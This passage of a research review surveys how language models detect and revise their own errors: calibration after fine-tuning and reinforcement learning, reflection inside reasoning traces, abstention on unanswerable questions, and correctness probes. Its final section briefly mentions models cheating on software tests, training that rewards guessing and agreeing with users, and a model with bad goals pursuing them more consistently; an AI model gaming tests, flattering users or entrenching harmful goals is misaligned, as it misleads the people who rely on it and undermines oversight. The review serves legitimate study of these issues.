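|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 6 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29 | 68 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model needs sufficient Korean reasoning ability before reinforcement learning can help. Their results fit this, but the tuning also provided examples of self-correction, which could also explain the improvement. Other ways of tuning on the same texts led to smaller gains after reinforcement learning, so the examples alone were not enough.

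The paper attributes Qwen3-8B's low score on GSM8K to the fact that the model can solve most of the problems without correction. That is not a full explanation, because the test used only problems the model had answered wrongly. For the same reason, the test could not measure how often right answers are changed to wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points after tuning and reinforcement learning, much less than the correction rates did.

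### What training does to confidence

Methods that use uncertainty to decide when to revise an answer depend on confidence scores, which training can distort. *Know When You're Wrong* (March 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning encourages good calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident.

Suppose that, for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it gives A with probability p, the average supervised loss is:

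−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, which matches how often A is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is:

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the model should always give A, with 100% confidence. A strong KL penalty would stop p before it reached 1. DPO has a similar effect, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens.

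To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. For multiple-choice questions and other tasks with fixed answers, they took confidence from the probability of the chosen answer. For other tasks, they used a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

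| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best-calibrated confidence. The paper's claim that the other two methods degraded reliability is only partly supported, since both slightly reduced calibration error and only DPO lowered AUROC. The researchers attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays overconfident. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration after reinforcement learning. Testing whether reinforcement learning harms calibration would require starting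 from a well-calibrated model.

The difference matters for choosing a threshold. In a related test, a system looked up documents when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%. A system that requests revisions would face the same problem, but it could still rank answers by confidence, since reinforcement learning left that ranking about as informative as before.

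### Rewarding accurate statements of uncertainty

Developers can also include confidence in the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state, for each sentence, a confidence that matches how often they give the same information when sampled repeatedly. They call this faithful calibration, whereas ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with whether the answer is correct.

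For each response, the software computes the share of sentences with accurate confidence statements, and the model predicts that share. The quality of the prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of four statements are accurate and the model predicts that only one is, Z is 1 − (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.75. When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z, which is 1.75 here and would be 2 for a perfect prediction. The overall reward also depends on the accuracy of the answer, ordinary calibration and format.

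The models trained on 2,000 factual questions. The table shows averages over ten sets of questions. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score measures the squared difference between the model's consistency and correctness, so lower is better:

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
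| Llama-3.1-8B, with the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the multiplier | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier improved faithfulness for both models, but it worsened Llama's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. More faithful confidence is therefore not always a better guide to errors, because a model can be consistently wrong.

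Rewarding the model for a small squared gap between its stated confidence and its correctness, as ConfTuner's loss does, would address this directly. In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time, the model would get the highest average reward by stating 70% confidence in A. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that use such rewards, but their own experiments do not test whether better confidence statements lead to better revisions.

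## Reflection inside the reasoning of current models

Reasoning models often check and revise their work before giving a final answer. A model may work out an answer, write "Wait, let me double-check" and continue for thousands of tokens. Because no new request separates the first answer from the revision, researchers have to look for earlier answers within the reasoning. Stav and colleagues tested a different kind of revision, a separate second pass, which improved several newer models.

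### How often the answer changes

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five mathematics collections, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A separate language model read the reasoning line by line and marked every line that gave a candidate answer to the problem. A program compared each candidate with the answer key, so the marking model did not have to solve the problem. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and judged 94% of them correctly extracted.

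Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%.

These shares can be much lower than the fraction of errors a model fixes. Suppose a model first gets eight of ten problems right and then reflects five times on each. It confirms the eight right answers in all 40 reflections on them. It corrects one of the two wrong answers at the first reflection and confirms the new answer in the next four, and it repeats the other wrong answer five times. Only one of the 50 reflections (2%) is corrective, but the model has fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

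The real gains were smaller than in this example. Reflections after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which increased the number of confirmations.

### Whether a confirming check is wasted

The confirmatory category combines checks that correctly repeat a right answer with checks that fail by repeating a wrong one. A check that confirms a right answer may still have been worth making, because its result was not known in advance.

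Kang and colleagues tested the value of these checks by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer:

| Problems | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| MATH | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
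| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

On MATH, stopping early saved almost half the tokens but more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On average, continuing to reason removed about a fifth of the errors the model made when it stopped early. Some of the 3.8-point loss may come from the detector stopping too soon, because reflection added less than that for each of the eight models in the main analysis.

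A second small model tried to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help. When it predicted that reflection would help, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens, so the question gave only a rough indication of where checks were useful.

A more selective method removes only some of the checks. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that affirm what the model has already written, often after a correct step. They used Qwen2.5-72B to label these reflections in a small reasoning model's solutions to 500 MATH problems. Qwen's labels were 80.6% accurate on a hand-checked sample.

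The first word of an affirming reflection, such as "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When the researchers sampled again from the same point, the model often continued solving the problem instead of checking it. They therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it was below a threshold such as 0.3. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4–18.7% and kept accuracy nearly the same.

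These results suggest that many of the checks a model starts with low probability are unnecessary, although adding "Wait" made models correct many inserted errors in Tsui's experiments. The low probability reflects uncertainty about whether to check, which is different from uncertainty about the answer.

Checks at fixed intervals can be even less useful. *ReFlect* (2026) reports an experiment that prompted a Qwen model and a Llama model to reflect every few steps. Over 90% of the reflections were standard statements that there were no issues, and reflection changed the answer in one of 60 Qwen runs and none of 60 Llama runs.

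### Corrections before the first complete answer

A model can also detect a wrong sign or a missed case before it produces any candidate answer. Kang and colleagues' method counts this as part of reaching the first answer, so the low corrective share they report does not measure how often models repair individual steps.

There is evidence that much of the useful checking happens during the first solution. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided the reasoning of several models into a first solution and later ones. For Qwen3-8B, reflections were 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first, and detected shallower problems. The researchers then inserted prompts pointing out an early error. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it refused to correct it in 31.1% of cases and made only a superficial change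 in 64.2%, which leaves about 5% for true corrections. Because the prompts pointed out the error, this experiment tested whether the model would repair it, not whether the model could detect it.

Jiang and colleagues argue that later solutions do more harm than good. Their table leaves out cases where both the first and later solutions were right. Among the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, 15.5% went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. About 6% of wrong first solutions were therefore corrected later. Across the five models and two sets of problems in the table, this rate ranges from 1% to 8%. The share of right first solutions that later became wrong can't be calculated without the cases that stayed right.

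Kang and colleagues found the opposite net effect for the same model on the same competition: letting it continue past its first answer raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.8%. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions themselves, while Kang and colleagues judged the final answer. A wrong second solution does no harm if the model then returns to its first answer. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracy gains from a method that discards later solutions, but the method also intervenes in the first solution, so those gains do not show whether continuing past the first answer helps or hurts.

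*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first reasoning step was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too, and concluded that self-correction in reasoning models "appears to be overstated". But hard problems would produce the same pattern, because they make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong.

Some revisions leave no written trace, so a count of written candidate answers would miss them. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through successive internal states instead of text. In 32% of cases, one option led for at least three steps before another overtook it and became the final answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

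*AbductionBench* (2026) uses a finer measure for written reasoning. A language model judge reads the whole chain and counts how many times in each step the reasoning model identifies an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction as a result. The judge separately marks steps with contradictions that the reasoning model never identifies. Applying this measure to the reasoning of the eight models above could show how many corrections they make before their first answer.

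Checks can also involve real computation, even when they only confirm an answer. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. The word "incorrect" in its output therefore depended on an identifiable internal process. The puzzle is very easy to check, so this result does not show that checks on harder tasks are equally reliable.

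### What training on reflections improves

Kang and colleagues also tested whether reflections in the training data teach a model to correct itself. They built training sets from long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, cutting the reasoning after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and let the original model finish each response. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate per solution covered 6,754 questions and the set with six covered 3,405.

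They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these sets. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on six candidates instead of one raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections exposed the models to more ways of solving each problem.

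Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points but the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Another experiment varied the share of training solutions that included a correction from a wrong candidate to a right one. All the sets used the same 6,000 or so problems. The correction rate in the table is the probability that a wrong candidate is followed by a right one:

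| Solutions with a correction | Llama, correction rate | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, correction rate | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

More examples of correction did not make either model better at correcting itself. Distribution shift may be part of the reason, because the mistakes came from Qwen3-8B rather than the models being trained. The solutions without a corrected candidate may also have contained repairs to individual steps, which would make the sets less different than they appear.

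*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports better results from fine-tuning a model on its own critiques, filtered with an answer key, and then using reinforcement learning to reward effective reflection. Both accuracy and the quality of self-correction improved, but models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the fine-tuning. According to the paper, a model may also become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

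### Repeated failures on an open-ended task

Mathematical problems have one right answer, which makes a correction easy to recognise. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, instead asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. A well-known example asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question.

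Three language models judged the questions. If a question failed, and only then, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. The signal to revise therefore came from outside the model. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the original question. Chance alone would have produced a rate of 74.7%, about 11 points lower, because a few kinds of fault were very common. In one case, o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it was not part of the test, and chose it again after the judges rejected it.

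Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another chance. The published pass rates only partly support this. When the models had to invent questions, about 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, retries succeeded more often than first attempts (about 44% versus 29%), so the verdict or the advice may have helped there. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three forms of advice.

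The paper also reports that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models, 3.6 points compared with 11.1, but these figures do not match the overall gain of 21.1 points. In its results for individual models, both groups gained an average of about 21.6 points, which suggests no difference between them. The judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers, which adds uncertainty to these results.

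### Doubt in the reasoning, confidence in the answer

A model may express doubt and still give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much of a medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight is not stated. A model abstains if it asks for the weight, expresses uncertainty or says that it cannot answer.

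The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the models often made up information missing from the questions. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

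When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer did not reflect. However, counting these doubts as abstentions produced more false alarms, because they also appeared in the reasoning for answerable questions. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

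Rewards for right answers may explain some of this behaviour. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards bias models towards definite answers. In one model family with published checkpoints from each training stage, models abstained less often after the stage that used this kind of reward.

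Later work supports the view that detecting a problem and acting on it are separate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, yet fail to abstain when it has none. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten steps of self-distillation corrected this behaviour, while a probe for missing information gave much the same results before and after training. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responded to missing information, rather than whether it detected it.

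Detection can still be the problem on other tasks. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preferences without giving them enough information to answer. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking alphabetically. Adding an explicit "uncertain" option eliminated this in some settings but not others.

### Reading correctness from internal states

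In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap on questions that do have answers. They divided the reasoning of six open models into sections at words such as "wait" and "verify", and labelled the answer in each section as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the model's internal state at the end of the section.

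For a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe could predict correctness to some extent even before the model wrote its answer. But a probe trained on MATH reached only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, and its confidence was badly calibrated on AIME problems. A system that relied on such a probe would need labelled examples from the kind of task it handles.

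The researchers then used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked likely to be right. With a confidence threshold of 0.85, accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning, and the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens. At similar reasoning lengths, a probe-based rule reached 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of answers reached about 82.5%.

These results show that the model often continues when information in its network could justify stopping. They are weaker evidence that it could correct more errors, because stopping early can protect a right answer from a later mistake but cannot produce one the model has not yet found. The AUROC also pools answers to different problems, so a probe could do well partly by recognising easy problems. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would show how much the probe detects about the answer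 itself.

### Measurements on 2026 models

No one appears to have published counts of how often reflections confirm or correct an earlier answer in the leading closed models of 2026. Outside researchers usually cannot see these models' full reasoning, so they cannot repeat Kang and colleagues' analysis. They can still compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, did this for six models in July 2026. The models read three short answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, so style pointed the wrong way. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In the table, a positive correlation means that the model was more confident when it was right:

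| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 | 68 of 114 |

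Accuracy and average confidence come from tests without added context, while the correlations also include three other versions of the prompt. Only Claude's confidence helped identify its errors, and only weakly. A rule that requested a revision when confidence was low would have chosen poorly which answers to revise for three of the other models.

After each test, Lee revealed the true authors and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. A convincing explanation of an error is therefore poor evidence of good judgment. But the study does not measure self-correction, because the models gave their explanations after learning the correct answers and had no chance to revise their own. It also used only three texts. In a sign of progress, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer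 in 15 sessions, sometimes stating that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text, whereas GPT-4o never declined.

### Error-catching and AI alignment

The gap between detecting a problem and acting on it also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One argument is that models better at catching their own errors would be safer for two reasons. First, developers plan to use AI to help with alignment research, where a persuasive but wrong argument could lead them to trust an unsafe system. Second, a model that checked a planned action against its instructions and usual values could catch occasional lapses, such as deciding to cheat on a software test.

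Better error-catching would also make models more capable and could bring dangerous systems sooner, and it is uncertain whether the safety benefit would outweigh this risk. The checks would also stabilise whatever goals a model already had, so a model with bad goals could pursue them more consistently.

The experiments with probes and unanswerable questions support the premise that models contain information about their errors which they do not fully use. But these experiments used factual and mathematical questions, and a model that can detect a wrong sum may not detect a conflict with its values. Better detection also would not remove a tendency to agree with users if training continued to reward agreement.
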